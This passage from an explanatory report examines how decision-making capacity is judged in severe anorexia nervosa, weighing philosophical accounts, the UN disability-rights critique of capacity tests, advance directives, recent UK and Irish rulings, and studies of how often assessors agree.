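They also show how easily assessors could explain the same behaviour differently. If a man wants treatment but runs from the needle, one assessor might say that his fear conflicts with his considered wishes, another that it overwhelms his thinking, and a third that it is too irrational to count as a reason. Harcarik and colleagues would say that the fear blocks access to his values. All four explanations are plausible, and his behaviour may not show which is right.

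Hermann and colleagues conclude that assessing emotion depends more on understanding the whole person, often through empathy, than on measurement. They recommend that assessors judge each case flexibly, state the values that guide them and check their judgements with other people. This might well help assessors understand Anna better, but it would also make Appelbaum's demand for proof of reliability hard to meet. If Anna lost the final say because of an assessor's overall impression, she would have much less to argue against than if the assessor had identified a false belief.

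### Wanting to eat and being unable to

van Elburg and colleagues describe an invented patient called Emma. She is 39, has had anorexia since she was 15, and has a body mass index of 13. She doesn't want to die, but she can't change how she eats. They call this the "want but cannot" situation and say that clinicians see it often. It is the easiest case for someone who wants to respect a patient's values, because Emma wants to change too. An assessor would look for a gap between what she decides and what she does, which might be visible at a single meal.

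Anna refuses the tube and says she wants to refuse it, so there is no obvious gap between what she wants and what she does. Her psychiatrist could ask whether she has ever tried to eat more and failed, or whether she would accept the tube if the fear went away. Craigie and Davies quote the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, who describes compulsion as motivation that is largely impervious to both a person's values and common techniques of self-control. If Anna's wish to live never affects what she does about food, she could be acting under compulsion by that definition, even though she chooses to refuse. The definition would not apply to someone like E, who has few values left that conflict with staying thin.

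English courts accept severe difficulty of control as a ground for incapacity in anorexia. Craigie and Davies compare this with how the courts treat alcohol dependence. Ms X had both conditions. The judge found that she lacked capacity to decide about her anorexia but had capacity to decide about drinking, which could also have killed her. He relied on experts who said she seemed to choose when and how much to drink. One noted that she could take into account the calories in alcohol. Craigie and Davies find this puzzling, because the experts and the court thought her fear of gaining weight took away her capacity to decide about her anorexia.

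The difference may come from two ideas of compulsion. The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue that nobody is compelled to take heroin, because even people who depend on it can respond to strong incentives not to take it. On this view, compulsion means having no choice at all. Charland thought dependence could undermine capacity even when a person still has a choice, because it makes her give too much weight to the drug's benefits. Craigie and Davies argue that the courts use something like Charland's idea for anorexia and may have used the narrower one for Ms X's drinking.

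They find no good reason for treating alcohol dependence and anorexia differently. Diseases caused directly by alcohol killed 7,327 people in the United Kingdom in 2016, so the stakes aren't obviously lower for alcohol dependence. They suspect that judges' and experts' attitudes to drinkers and people with anorexia influence their judgments. The suspicion is reasonable, but they found only one reported case, Ms X's, that considered alcohol dependence as a possible ground for incapacity.

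Adding self-control to the capacity test wouldn't necessarily fix this. The English law of diminished responsibility, which can reduce murder to manslaughter, already refers to self-control. In *R v Tandy*, a woman with chronic alcoholism strangled her daughter after drinking most of a bottle of vodka. The court held that her defence would fail if she had any choice about drinking that day. In *R v Wood*, the Court of Appeal later accepted that giving in to a craving could be involuntary. The law referred to control throughout, but judges changed their view of how much control a person had to lose.

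Charland's version also leaves the assessor judging the content of Anna's values, which is difficult. He can't say that she gives too much weight to being thin without some idea of how much weight it deserves.

### Mistakes about one's own welfare

Hawkins is willing to judge the outcome of a choice, within limits. She argues that reasoning matters because people who can't reason coherently are likely to defeat their own aims, and that in medicine the usual aim is the patient's own good. She therefore defines capacity as the ability to look after one's own interests at least as well as most people can. Someone with that ability may still choose to sacrifice her interests, for instance to spare her family expense.

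Hawkins would keep the four abilities test. A patient who passes it would lack capacity only if she also met both of these requirements:

- there is good evidence that she is making a serious prudential mistake, which means irrevocably choosing something much worse for her than another option that is easily available
- she has a condition that is known to make people more likely than usual to make such mistakes

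To judge whether a choice is a serious mistake, assessors would consider how happy the patient is likely to be, how much she could take part in relationships and projects that matter to her, and how much she would suffer. They would consider these from the point of view she would have while living with the results, which might differ from her current one.

The second requirement needs research. Many people with anorexia die after refusing treatment, but Hawkins says that assessors can't assume death was a mistake for them. Researchers would have to follow patients over time to find out whether those who recover generally have good lives. She allows that the relevant group might be people who have had the diagnosis for less than a certain number of years.

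That matters for Anna. Terence, Hawkins's invented patient, was diagnosed only two years ago and still has a high chance of full recovery. Hawkins thinks he is throwing away many years he would have found worth living. She doesn't think this is clear for many patients with severe and enduring anorexia, whose chances of full recovery are very low and who often report a poor quality of life. Such a patient counts as competent if it isn't clear that she is making a serious mistake.

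One proposed definition of severe and enduring anorexia, which van Elburg and colleagues reprint, requires more than three years of illness, at least two properly delivered treatments of proven value, and continuing symptoms that impair the patient's life. Anna has been ill for ten years, so her psychiatrist would need to know what treatment she has had. If she has never had good specialist care, he might expect her to recover and be glad to be alive. If several good programmes have failed, he probably couldn't be confident of this. Donna also needed only a course of antibiotics to survive her infection, while Anna's recovery would take long treatment that she dreads and that might not work, so it is hard to describe recovery as easily available to her.

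On Hawkins's view, Anna could therefore have the final say while Terence does not, even though they reason the same way from the same value. Hawkins could reply that protecting a patient matters less when doctors have little to offer. That is a good reason not to force treatment on Anna, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to call her capable. Harcarik and colleagues, like English law, separate the question of whether a patient is capable from the question of whether to force treatment.

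The main danger of Hawkins's view is that doctors will judge patients incapable whenever they dislike the likely outcome of a choice. She admits that her proposal breaks the rule of value neutrality as usually stated, but argues that it respects the rule's purposes. One purpose is to stop doctors from imposing values that don't serve the patient by the patient's own standards, so assessors must judge welfare from the patient's perspective. The other is to leave people free to make mistakes, so the proposal applies only to those whose condition makes serious mistakes unusually likely. Hawkins rejects a simpler proposal by Pickering and colleagues, which would let the harmfulness of a choice count against capacity by itself in some cases.

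She would also restrict these assessments to specially trained professionals. Several of them would have to justify their views to one another, and the patient's decision would stand unless they agreed it was a serious mistake. This would help protect patients from one overbearing doctor, but it would help less if all the assessors worked in eating disorder services and were too optimistic about the treatment they provided.

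Hass supports judging prudential mistakes openly, because patients and families can at least dispute a judgement they can see. But if Anna's doctors predicted that in five years she would be glad of treatment, she would find that hard to dispute, because she couldn't prove them wrong now.

In *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) suggest that Hawkins's verdicts may depend on an idea of authenticity after all. Terence's choice may look like a mistake because it doesn't seem to reflect who he really is. The paper describes a survey in which Americans read about a character with substantial cognitive decline who expressed a preference about treatment. Most would have followed the preference, and they were more likely to do so if they thought the character was still his true self. Toomey and colleagues suggest that a decision's fit with the patient's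 true self might explain when to respect it, whether or not the patient passes the cognitive tests.

The survey can't establish that, since it measured what ordinary people think, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary people may be wrong. Hawkins can also explain her verdict about Donna without appealing to a true self. Donna had recovered from depression before, so her doctors could predict that she would enjoy her work and friends again. A similar prediction is harder to make for Anna, because successful treatment would probably change what she cares about. Her assessors would have to decide whether the view of her welfare she would hold after recovery should count for more than the one she holds now.

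## The disability-rights case against capacity tests

Many disability-rights lawyers and campaigners think a patient shouldn't have to pass any test, including those proposed so far, before doctors must follow her decision. In their view, Anna's psychiatrist should ask what help she needs to make the decision, give her that help, and then do what she decides.

The legal basis for the disability-rights case is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, under which disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the Convention, interpreted the article to mean that people keep legal capacity whatever their mental abilities. It said governments must therefore stop appointing substitutes to decide for disabled adults and support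 them in deciding for themselves. It also said that anyone who has to work out what a person wants must go by her will and preferences, not her best interests.

The United Kingdom has ratified the Convention, but individuals can't rely on it in English courts. The National Elf Service, a website about health research, explains in *Disability rights, mental health treatment and the United Nations* (2019) that Parliament would have to repeal both the Mental Health Act and the Mental Capacity Act to comply with the Committee's reading of the Convention.

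### Why incapacity shouldn't remove a person's say

The Committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to use them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is the decision-making ability that assessors test. Capacity laws make legal capacity depend on mental capacity. The Committee compares this with the way many countries once took legal capacity away from women when they married. Few people today would accept evidence that some wives managed money badly as a justification for those laws.

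Laws remove legal capacity because of a person's diagnosis, the bad results of her choice, or how she makes decisions. The Committee rejects all three grounds, including the last, which is the basis of the four abilities test and the English Act. It objects that governments apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that assessors can't accurately judge how someone's mind works.

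English law discriminates in this way. A stubborn man who won't think about anything his surgeon tells him keeps the right to refuse surgery because nothing is wrong with his mind or brain, but Anna can lose the right to refuse a feeding tube if she weighs the facts just as badly. The objection about reading minds is also serious for anorexia, where assessors can attribute the same refusal to fear, compulsion or an altered value.

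The Committee's emphasis on support also matters because how well someone decides depends partly on the help she has had. A frightened patient who can't follow a doctor's explanation during a ward round might manage well the next day with a friend beside her. An assessor who finds on the first day that she lacks capacity has partly measured the help the hospital gave her, and the hospital then takes the decision away because of its own failure.

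The Committee also says forced treatment is ineffective, but cites no source. Elwyn's account of restraint and sedation is a reason to take the harm of forced treatment seriously. But a feeding tube can keep a starving patient alive even if she hates it and relapses later, so the Committee's general claim that forced treatment is ineffective is too strong for a case like Anna's.

### How supported decision-making works

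Under supported decision-making, a person can choose one or more people she trusts to help her with particular kinds of decision. They might explain information, talk through the options, help her communicate or speak up for her. She might prefer someone who has had the same illness, or an independent advocate. She can refuse support or end it at any time.

The Committee says governments must provide support that is free or nearly free and available to people with the greatest needs, including those whose way of communicating only a few people understand. The law must recognise the supporters a person chooses, so that a hospital can check who they are. Other people must be able to challenge a supporter who isn't following the person's will and preferences. Governments must also protect people from undue influence, which shows in fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation.

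Suppose Anna chooses her aunt and a woman who has recovered from anorexia. They ask the doctors how long the tube would stay in, whether Anna could help set the pace of feeding, and what would happen if she changed her mind. The woman who has recovered tells her what the first months of gaining weight were like. Her aunt reminds her that she has said she doesn't want to die, and asks how that fits with refusing. They may try hard to persuade her, but they can't threaten her or lie about the risks. If she still refuses, they tell the doctors, who have to accept her refusal.

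English law already requires this kind of help, and Anna's psychiatrist could arrange most of it now. If the help doesn't work, an assessor in England can find that she lacks capacity and pass the decision to someone else, whereas in the Committee's system her supporters keep helping and the decision stays hers.

If others can't determine what a person wants after significant efforts, they may act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences. For a man in a coma, for example, they might ask what he had said, how he had lived and what he would probably choose. The Committee doesn't explain how to settle disagreements, and *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* notes that the guidance is too general to resolve every controversy over Article 12.

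### When a preference conflicts with a long-held will

The phrase "will and preferences" is hard to apply when the two conflict. Anna's present preference is to refuse the tube, but she also wants to live, and doctors can't give effect to both. The Committee requires them to respect a person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis, and to treat her only with her free and informed consent. Because Anna can say clearly what she wants, doctors can't turn to a best interpretation of her will and preferences, and must accept her refusal. This rule gives a definite answer, but it puts her present preference above everything else she has stood for.

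The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will from her preferences. In his account, her will consists of her deeply held and fairly stable values, beliefs and commitments, while a preference is what she is inclined to choose now. When they clash seriously, he thinks the will should normally prevail. Doctors could then treat someone against her present wishes in order to carry out her will, rather than to do what they think is good for her.

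Szmukler's account works well for a man who has saved for thirty years to leave his daughter a house but wants to give all the money to strangers during a week of mania. His family can describe what he was like before, and he will probably agree with them afterward. Anna's doctors have much less to compare her refusal with. She has wanted to be thin for ten years, so they can't dismiss that wish as a passing preference. They would need evidence that her wish to live is more central to her, such as a course she has applied for or a friend she plans to live with. If they found some, Szmukler's account would support feeding her. It would also protect the preference of E, the invented patient who had given up nearly everything to be thin, because that preference agrees with her will.

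Szmukler wants to keep a test of decision-making ability but remove the discrimination from it. He and the lawyer John Dawson have argued for a "fusion law", in which the same test governs involuntary treatment for physical and mental illness and a diagnosis gives doctors no extra powers. Northern Ireland passed a law of this kind in 2016. The law only partly answers the Committee, because its capacity test has the same requirement about the mind or brain as the English one. The stubborn man would therefore keep his right to refuse surgery in Northern Ireland too.

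Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments*, replied that interpreting a person's will must be radically different from assessing her decision-making ability, and that assessors can't use a capacity test to decide which of her preferences to follow. Instead, Flynn wrote, supporters should be able to give a reasonable account of how they reached their interpretation. That would be an improvement on finding only that Anna "cannot weigh" information. But if her aunt concluded that Anna's will was to live, and doctors fed her on that basis, Anna would lose the decision just as she would if she failed a capacity test. If the aunt's conclusion could never override a clear refusal, it would make no difference to what happened to Anna.

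### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

A patient can reduce this uncertainty by saying beforehand which of her wishes should prevail. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, someone who is well tells doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she refuses at the time. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

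Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied what patients think of these directives. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for an advance care plan to be followed even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77 per cent) said yes, 120 (13 per cent) were neutral and 90 (10 per cent) said no.

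The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them wrote down.

| View | People | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | 411 said that illness distorted their thinking |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | 36 had practical concerns, such as a plan going out of date |
| Against | 65 (12%) | 33 had practical concerns; 26 said their thinking when ill was still valid; 26 feared harm to rights or self-respect |

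Many of the supporters knew from experience what detention was like, since 36 per cent had been detained in hospital, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents. One supporter, who had already given staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed mania and got important things done during it, but expected psychiatrists to insist on treating it.

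Gergel and colleagues think these answers challenge the Committee's view that involuntary treatment necessarily violates human rights. The answers show that the Committee doesn't speak for all psychiatric patients. But only 5.61 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers as well as patients, and respondents were first told that some people thought the statements were a good idea. The question also didn't mention forced treatment, so someone could have said yes while thinking of a plan to stay out of hospital. The 77 per cent is a better guide than the 82, because people who answered neutrally were much less likely to explain their answers.

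Directives don't need unanimous support, though. Someone who values her manic periods needn't sign one, provided nobody pressures her. The bigger practical problem may be that few people make advance plans. In two surveys covered by *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, about 11 and 17 per cent of people with bipolar disorder had formally recorded requests for treatment, and about 10 and 6 per cent had formally recorded refusals.

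The Committee's position is unclear. It strongly supports advance planning and says that the person herself should decide when her plan takes effect, without any capacity assessment. But it also calls for an end to forced treatment, and a patient who physically resists treatment is clearly refusing it, even if she agreed to it in advance. Most of the survey's respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had lost the ability to decide, which would again require a capacity test.

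Anna could avoid that test by choosing a trigger anyone can measure. She might write a directive telling doctors to feed her if her body mass index falls below 14, whatever she says at the time. But she would need to be well when she wrote it, and she has no well periods between episodes, as most people with bipolar disorder do. If she signed soon after a hospital had restored her weight, she might later say she had agreed only so she could go home. And a directive couldn't help with a first episode, or with E, who would never sign one.

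### Whether some test is unavoidable

Appelbaum thinks the Committee's rules would leave the people they are meant to help unprotected. In *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2016), he argues that doctors would have to accept a refusal of life-saving treatment for pneumonia from any patient able to say no, even one who was delirious or psychotic. He adds that no one could stop a person in a manic phase from spending a lifetime's savings. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) has asked the Committee to reconsider, and wants the Convention amended to make clear that protecting people who lack capacity is legitimate.

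The delirious patient is a difficult case for the Committee. Suppose a woman comes to hospital asking for antibiotics. That evening, feverish and convinced that the nurses are poisoning her, she pushes the drip away. More explanation won't help until the fever falls, and she may die first. If her supporters say that her real will is to have the antibiotics, they have decided that her refusal doesn't count because of the state she is in. They have made something like a capacity judgement, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a patient ought to have.

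Medical and legal critics see this as a decisive reason to keep some test. It is a strong reason, but it doesn't show that the present tests are good or that they should apply as widely as they do. Donnelly (2016) takes a middle position in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*. She wants legislation to give will and preferences more weight and to provide more support, but rejects the idea that the law can or should abolish all substitute decisions.

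Some patients' organisations distrust arguments of this kind. In an open letter, ENUSP (2019), a European network of users and survivors of psychiatry, protested against an editorial in which Appelbaum urged governments to ignore the Convention where it would interfere with "a commonsense approach". They have a point, since doctors once thought it common sense to override any patient who refused a beneficial treatment. In a debate titled *The UK government should withdraw from the Convention* (Gosney and Bartlett, 2019), Gosney, a psychiatrist, thinks that enforcing the Convention would harm disabled people, while Bartlett defends it as a necessary challenge to the inequalities of the present system.

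### An Irish patient whose wishes counted without capacity

A court can keep the capacity test and still give a lot of weight to the wishes of someone who fails it. *Health Service Executive v P.J.*, which the Irish High Court published in May 2026, concerned a 78-year-old man with severe depression and psychotic features. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, he had become very frail, had broken several bones and was refusing most meals. Involuntary electroconvulsive therapy had helped him only briefly. In February 2025 his psychiatrist had written a letter recording his wish that staff offer treatment but never force it, and that they not try to resuscitate him. The psychiatrist didn't think he had capacity, so the letter wasn't a valid advance directive.

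The man also refused to take part in capacity assessments. Ms Justice Egan held that he was entitled to do so, and looked for other evidence. She found that he lacked capacity because he didn't believe what doctors told him about the likely effects of refusing, and so couldn't weigh them. But she gave "considerable weight" to his long-standing will and preference, The Irish Times reported, and ruled that doctors could lawfully withhold resuscitation, forced feeding and other coercive treatment, although he would probably die sooner.

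The judge had reasons besides his wishes. Restraining him could have broken more bones, she accepted that forced feeding probably wouldn't bring any lasting benefit, and his doctors didn't want to force-feed him. She also allowed the hospital to keep detaining him. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a court would follow such wishes against medical advice. It also doesn't settle what to do about values that an illness may have shaped, because the man's refusals and his depression were both long-standing.

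In another Irish case from the same year, the High Court made the opposite decision and let doctors tube-feed a man whose life was in danger (The Irish Times, *High Court allows medical staff to force feed man*, 2026). He was 21, had a lifelong intellectual disability and had gone 13 days without food. Anna is closer to him than to P.J. in age and in what feeding could achieve. English judges who decide such cases under the best interests standard also consider whether treatment is likely to work.

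### AGNI and consent without capacity

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave the wishes of people who lack capacity a direct but narrow legal effect in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (AGNI). The case was about Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people from unlawful deprivation of liberty. Since the *Cheshire West* ruling of 2014, courts had assumed that a person who lacked capacity to decide where to live could never validly consent to confinement there. If she was under continuous supervision and control and wasn't free to leave, the authorities had to treat her as deprived of her liberty, even if she was happy there.

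Seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. A person who lacks capacity can now give or withhold valid consent to her confinement by expressing her wishes and feelings, as long as she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about what she feels, nobody should infer that she consents.

Disability charities reacted to the decision with alarm, even though it might look like a victory for the disability-rights view. According to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*, a finding that someone was deprived of liberty used to trigger visits from two independent assessors, the appointment of a representative and a route to the Court of Protection. A resident who seems content may now have none of these. If she is quiet because she is afraid of the staff, a rule that respects her apparent wishes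 could leave her worse off than one that ignores them.

Finding out a person's wishes can be as hard as assessing their capacity. *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026), on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes TW, a care home resident who repeatedly objected to living there. A very experienced assessor had concluded that TW wasn't deprived of her liberty, but the assessor hadn't been able to engage with TW, and the local authority's own social worker thought the assessor's view was incomplete.

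Under AGNI, a person's "no" also has less force than her "yes". If she accepts her confinement, Article 5 may not apply. If she objects, the authorities may need legal authorisation to keep her there, and she can challenge her confinement in court, but her objection doesn't give her a right to leave. The ruling doesn't deal with refusals of medical treatment. If Anna lacked capacity and objected to being on a locked ward, her objection could help her get a hearing, but the judge could still authorise the tube.

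## How well assessors detect impaired capacity

Any capacity test, with or without a new criterion, depends on assessors being able to tell which patients can decide. There is little evidence on this in anorexia. In 2021, van Elburg and colleagues counted three studies that had used the MacCAT-T, the scored interview on the four abilities. Two were small studies of adolescents. Tan's ten patients did well, but 35 adolescents in the other study reasoned slightly worse than healthy peers. The third study was larger and followed adults for two years.

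### Two assessments of the same women

Elzakkers and colleagues (2016), in *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, studied 70 women with severe anorexia at a Dutch specialist centre. On average they were 27, had been ill for almost nine years and had a body mass index of 15.5. Psychiatrists with long experience of eating disorders judged each woman's capacity without knowing her MacCAT-T result. They thought 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, the figures were 43 and 25.

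The two methods often picked out different women, despite their similar totals. *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2018) compared the verdicts patient by patient and reported a kappa of 0.23, a level of agreement it called "questionable". Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

We can work out roughly what happened, because only one breakdown of the 68 women with both results fits the totals, the kappa and two percentages that Takimoto quotes from the study. This assumes that Takimoto attached one of those percentages to the wrong method, which seems to be the case.

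| | MacCAT-T: full | MacCAT-T: diminished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist: full | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Psychiatrist: diminished | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 43 | 25 | 68 |

The two methods agreed about 44 women. Given how often each method found a problem, about 37 agreements would be expected by chance. At least one method found a problem in 36 women, but both did in only 12.

This complicates the complaint that the MacCAT-T is too lenient with anorexia. The 11 women whom only the psychiatrists doubted could be patients like Anna, who reason well from a value the interview doesn't examine. But a theory about values doesn't explain the 13 women whom an experienced psychiatrist judged to have capacity but who did badly in the interview. Elzakkers and colleagues recommend using the MacCAT-T alongside clinical judgement in complex cases. For about one in three of these women, a doctor who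 did so would have got conflicting results.

Some of the conflict may come from the word "diminished". The MacCAT-T has no pass mark, so someone had to decide which scores counted as diminished. A psychiatrist might also call a woman's capacity diminished but still think she should have the final say. The two groups that the psychiatrists separated also had similar average scores for appreciation, 3.5 and 3.8 out of 4.

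The women the psychiatrists judged to have diminished capacity were thinner, had more often had treatment before and were less flexible in their thinking, but they hadn't been ill for longer. The psychiatrists still found full capacity in 43 per cent of the women with a body mass index below 15. Anna, with an index of 12, would be more likely than most to be judged to have diminished capacity, but it wouldn't be certain.

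Two doctors using the same method may also disagree about a patient. According to Elzakkers and colleagues, doctors who rely on clinical judgement alone often do. Doctors agree much more often when they use the MacCAT-T for schizophrenia and some other disorders, but researchers have hardly tested it in anorexia. For anorexia, the closest thing to a test of agreement is a survey in which doctors all read about the same patient.

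### One patient and 223 physicians

Takimoto gave physicians who treated eating disorders in three countries a written case of a patient with anorexia who refused treatment, and asked whether she had capacity.

| Country | Full capacity | Diminished, but able to decide | Lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (53) | 6 | 35 | 12 (23%) |
| United Kingdom (85) | 12 | 46 | 27 (32%) |
| United States (85) | 13 | 42 | 30 (35%) |

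The differences within each country are more worrying than the differences between countries, which could easily be chance. Two of the British physicians picked at random would have about a 44 per cent chance of disagreeing on whether this patient could decide, even though they had all read the same description. They might agree more at a bedside, where they could ask her questions, although they might also ask different questions and get different answers.

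Takimoto asked which of ten considerations mattered in assessing such patients, and compared the answers of the British and American physicians. Among those who found incapacity, 77 per cent stressed the patient's psychopathological values, against 57 per cent of those who found capacity. The physicians who found incapacity were less likely to stress the ability to express a choice (58 per cent against 73). The two groups didn't differ significantly on understanding, appreciation, reasoning or the ability to weigh competing factors. When ten items are compared, one modest difference may well be due to chance, so the result for expressing a choice is weaker than the result for values. The result for values suggests that the physicians disagreed about roughly the same thing as Tan and her critics. But a physician could also have reached a verdict first and then chosen the considerations that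 supported it.

Of the 30 American physicians who thought the patient lacked capacity, 27 cited the psychopathology of anorexia as a reason. In Britain, 14 of 27 did, and another eight cited reduced consciousness from malnutrition. Malnutrition is an uncontroversial reason, because a patient too starved to follow a conversation would fail any version of the test. But a physician who gives the psychopathology of anorexia as the whole explanation comes close to inferring incapacity from the diagnosis, which the rules forbid.

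The law also seems to influence what physicians look for. The ability to weigh competing factors, which resembles the English "use or weigh" test, mattered to 88 per cent of the British physicians, 61 per cent of the Americans and about half of the Japanese.

Even physicians who thought the patient had capacity might not have respected her refusal. Among those who thought she could decide, 37 of 55 in the United States would have respected it, as would 30 of 58 in Britain (by Takimoto's table; the text gives a lower percentage) and 7 of 41 in Japan. *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* reports similar answers from 73 members of the Japanese boards that review psychiatric detention. A third of them thought the patient in their case lacked capacity, and eight of the 48 who thought she had it would have respected her decision. In such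 a system, a more accurate capacity test would change the outcome for very few patients.

### What assessors bring to the judgement

Part of the disagreement may come from what doctors believe about anorexia before they meet the patient. For *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008), Tan, Doll and colleagues posted a questionnaire to senior psychiatrists in the United Kingdom, starting in October 2004, and 686 of 1,322 replied. Most respondents saw few patients with anorexia, and only 108 counted as specialists in eating disorders.

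The questionnaire described Mandy, a 16-year-old who weighs 75 per cent of what she should and feels too fat. She understands, "at least intellectually", that losing more weight could kill her, but she resists going into hospital. Her condition is serious but not yet life-threatening. Some 72 per cent of the psychiatrists agreed, at least slightly, that her anorexia meant her competence to refuse treatment was "almost certainly compromised". That statement gives the illness itself as the reason, though the psychiatrists may have been thinking of her belief that she is too fat, which would be a failure of appreciation. The same proportion thought that refusals in general come from the anorexia and don't fully reflect a patient's true wishes.

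Tan and colleagues also found that 87 per cent of the psychiatrists they surveyed disagreed that patients with severe anorexia can generally reason properly about treatment. This is hard to reconcile with the good scores some patients have had on the MacCAT-T. Perhaps the psychiatrists meant more by "reason properly" than the interview measures, since just as many thought that these patients had other difficulties in making treatment decisions. Or perhaps they underestimated their patients. The survey can't show which, because it measured only what psychiatrists believed.

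The answers varied by specialty. Eating disorder specialists tended to support compulsory treatment whether or not they thought a patient's ability to decide was impaired, while child and adolescent psychiatrists tended to support it when they thought that ability was impaired. So whether Mandy was overruled, and why, might depend on which clinic her family doctor had referred her to.

Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, interviewed eight psychiatrists in Stockholm for an hour or more each. The psychiatrists mostly defined capacity by the standard abilities, but when they discussed cases, what the patient had decided also affected their judgments. One counted a delusional patient's request for medication as a kind of capacity. Another said of seriously ill patients with paranoid schizophrenia who reject care, "I don't think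 they are competent." But when asked about patients in general medicine who ignored their doctors' advice, a psychiatrist answered that they understood the consequences and did it anyway.

There were exceptions. One trainee described a young woman who turned down antidepressants despite signs of serious illness. He thought she was competent because she had listened to the arguments and taken them into account. Eight interviews can't show how common either attitude is. Swedish law also gives psychiatrists little reason to distinguish the two ideas, because it doesn't define capacity and allows involuntary treatment without a finding of incapacity. Still, the pattern in the interviews is what we would expect if assessors judged the refusal first and then looked for a defect in the person refusing.

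*Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* calls it a bias to doubt a patient's capacity when she disagrees with her doctor but accept it when she agrees. Its authors have a stake in this, because they want some patients with long-standing anorexia to be able to stop treatment, and their proposal requires those patients to have capacity. The criticism is still fair, and people on the other side of the debate make it too. *Harm reduction in severe and long-standing Anorexia Nervosa*, a review that includes lived experience, warns that clinicians presume capacity too readily when a patient accepts a less demanding treatment plan. The patient may like the plan because it does not challenge her anorexia, and an underfunded service may like it because it is cheap.

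The Dutch study gives this some support. About 92 per cent of the women followed their treatment advice, so at most six of the 70 didn't. At least 18 of the 24 women whom the psychiatrists judged to have diminished capacity must therefore have followed it. A hospital that assessed capacity only after a refusal would have missed most of these 24. Because few of the women refused treatment, the study is also weaker evidence about refusals than it first seems.

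### What happened to the women later

If the women whose capacity the psychiatrists doubted later did worse, that might suggest the psychiatrists had noticed something real. Elzakkers and colleagues followed up with the 70 women after one and two years, and 50 were still taking part at the end.

Both groups gained weight, mostly in the first year, and became less depressed and anxious, but the women with diminished capacity stayed thinner. After two years, an estimated 54 per cent of them had had no remission, compared with 27 per cent of the others. But about the same share of each group had recovered fully (36 and 39 per cent). Two women whom the psychiatrists had judged to have diminished capacity died, one of complications of anorexia during the first year and the other after the study ended.

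The women also played a card game in which some packs pay well at first but lose money over time, and players have to learn by feel which to avoid. Over the two years, the women with full capacity came to play better than the others, and weight and mood didn't fully explain the difference. The gap between the two groups' appreciation scores also widened, to 2.9 against 3.8.

van Elburg and colleagues conclude that diminished capacity seems to matter for prognosis. That is reasonable, but predicting a bad outcome is different from detecting an inability to decide. An oncologist's sickest patients will usually do worst, and many of them can decide perfectly well about chemotherapy. The women with diminished capacity started out thinner, and 65 per cent had been in hospital before, against 36 per cent of the others. The researchers adjusted for weight, but the psychiatrists may have been responding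 to severity in ways that weight doesn't capture.

The card game is better evidence because it involves making decisions, but someone can be bad at gambling and still be clear about whether she wants a feeding tube. The researchers also grouped the women only by the psychiatrists' verdicts, so the results can't show whether the MacCAT-T would have predicted the outcomes better, or which method was right in the 24 cases where the two differed.

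### What patients say about compulsory treatment afterwards

Another possible check is to ask the patients. If Anna recovered and said she had been in no state to decide, her psychiatrist might feel vindicated.

Tan and colleagues asked 29 young women with current or recent anorexia about compulsory treatment, and all of them accepted it when it was needed to save life. Many had resisted treatment at the time and were now grateful. One said that the year before she would have gone on losing weight until she died, and hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left". Several thought a patient who accepted a high risk of death usually did so because of the disorder, and that this wasn't her true or settled view. Some said people at very low weights can't make this kind of decision.

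They were much less keen on compulsion as a treatment for the anorexia itself. Two thought it could help early on, before the illness took hold. Most thought that recovery needed some cooperation from the patient and that compulsion could do harm in the wrong circumstances. How their parents and clinicians treated them often mattered most to them. Some who had been given no choice trusted the people who had decided, and so didn't resent it.

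These views should count when deciding how to treat people, but they are weak evidence about who had capacity. Only two of the 29 had ever been under a formal compulsory order, although 15 had lost some freedom of choice in other ways, such as through threats of detention. Their median age was 17. The researchers recruited them through treatment centres and so would have missed most patients who avoid services.

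Similarly, *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* points out that doctors remember the thanks of patients who recovered and can overlook what compulsion was like for those who died anyway. It cites a series of 109 patients under compulsory orders in one eating disorder programme, where 24 per cent of the orders ended because the treatment wasn't helping.

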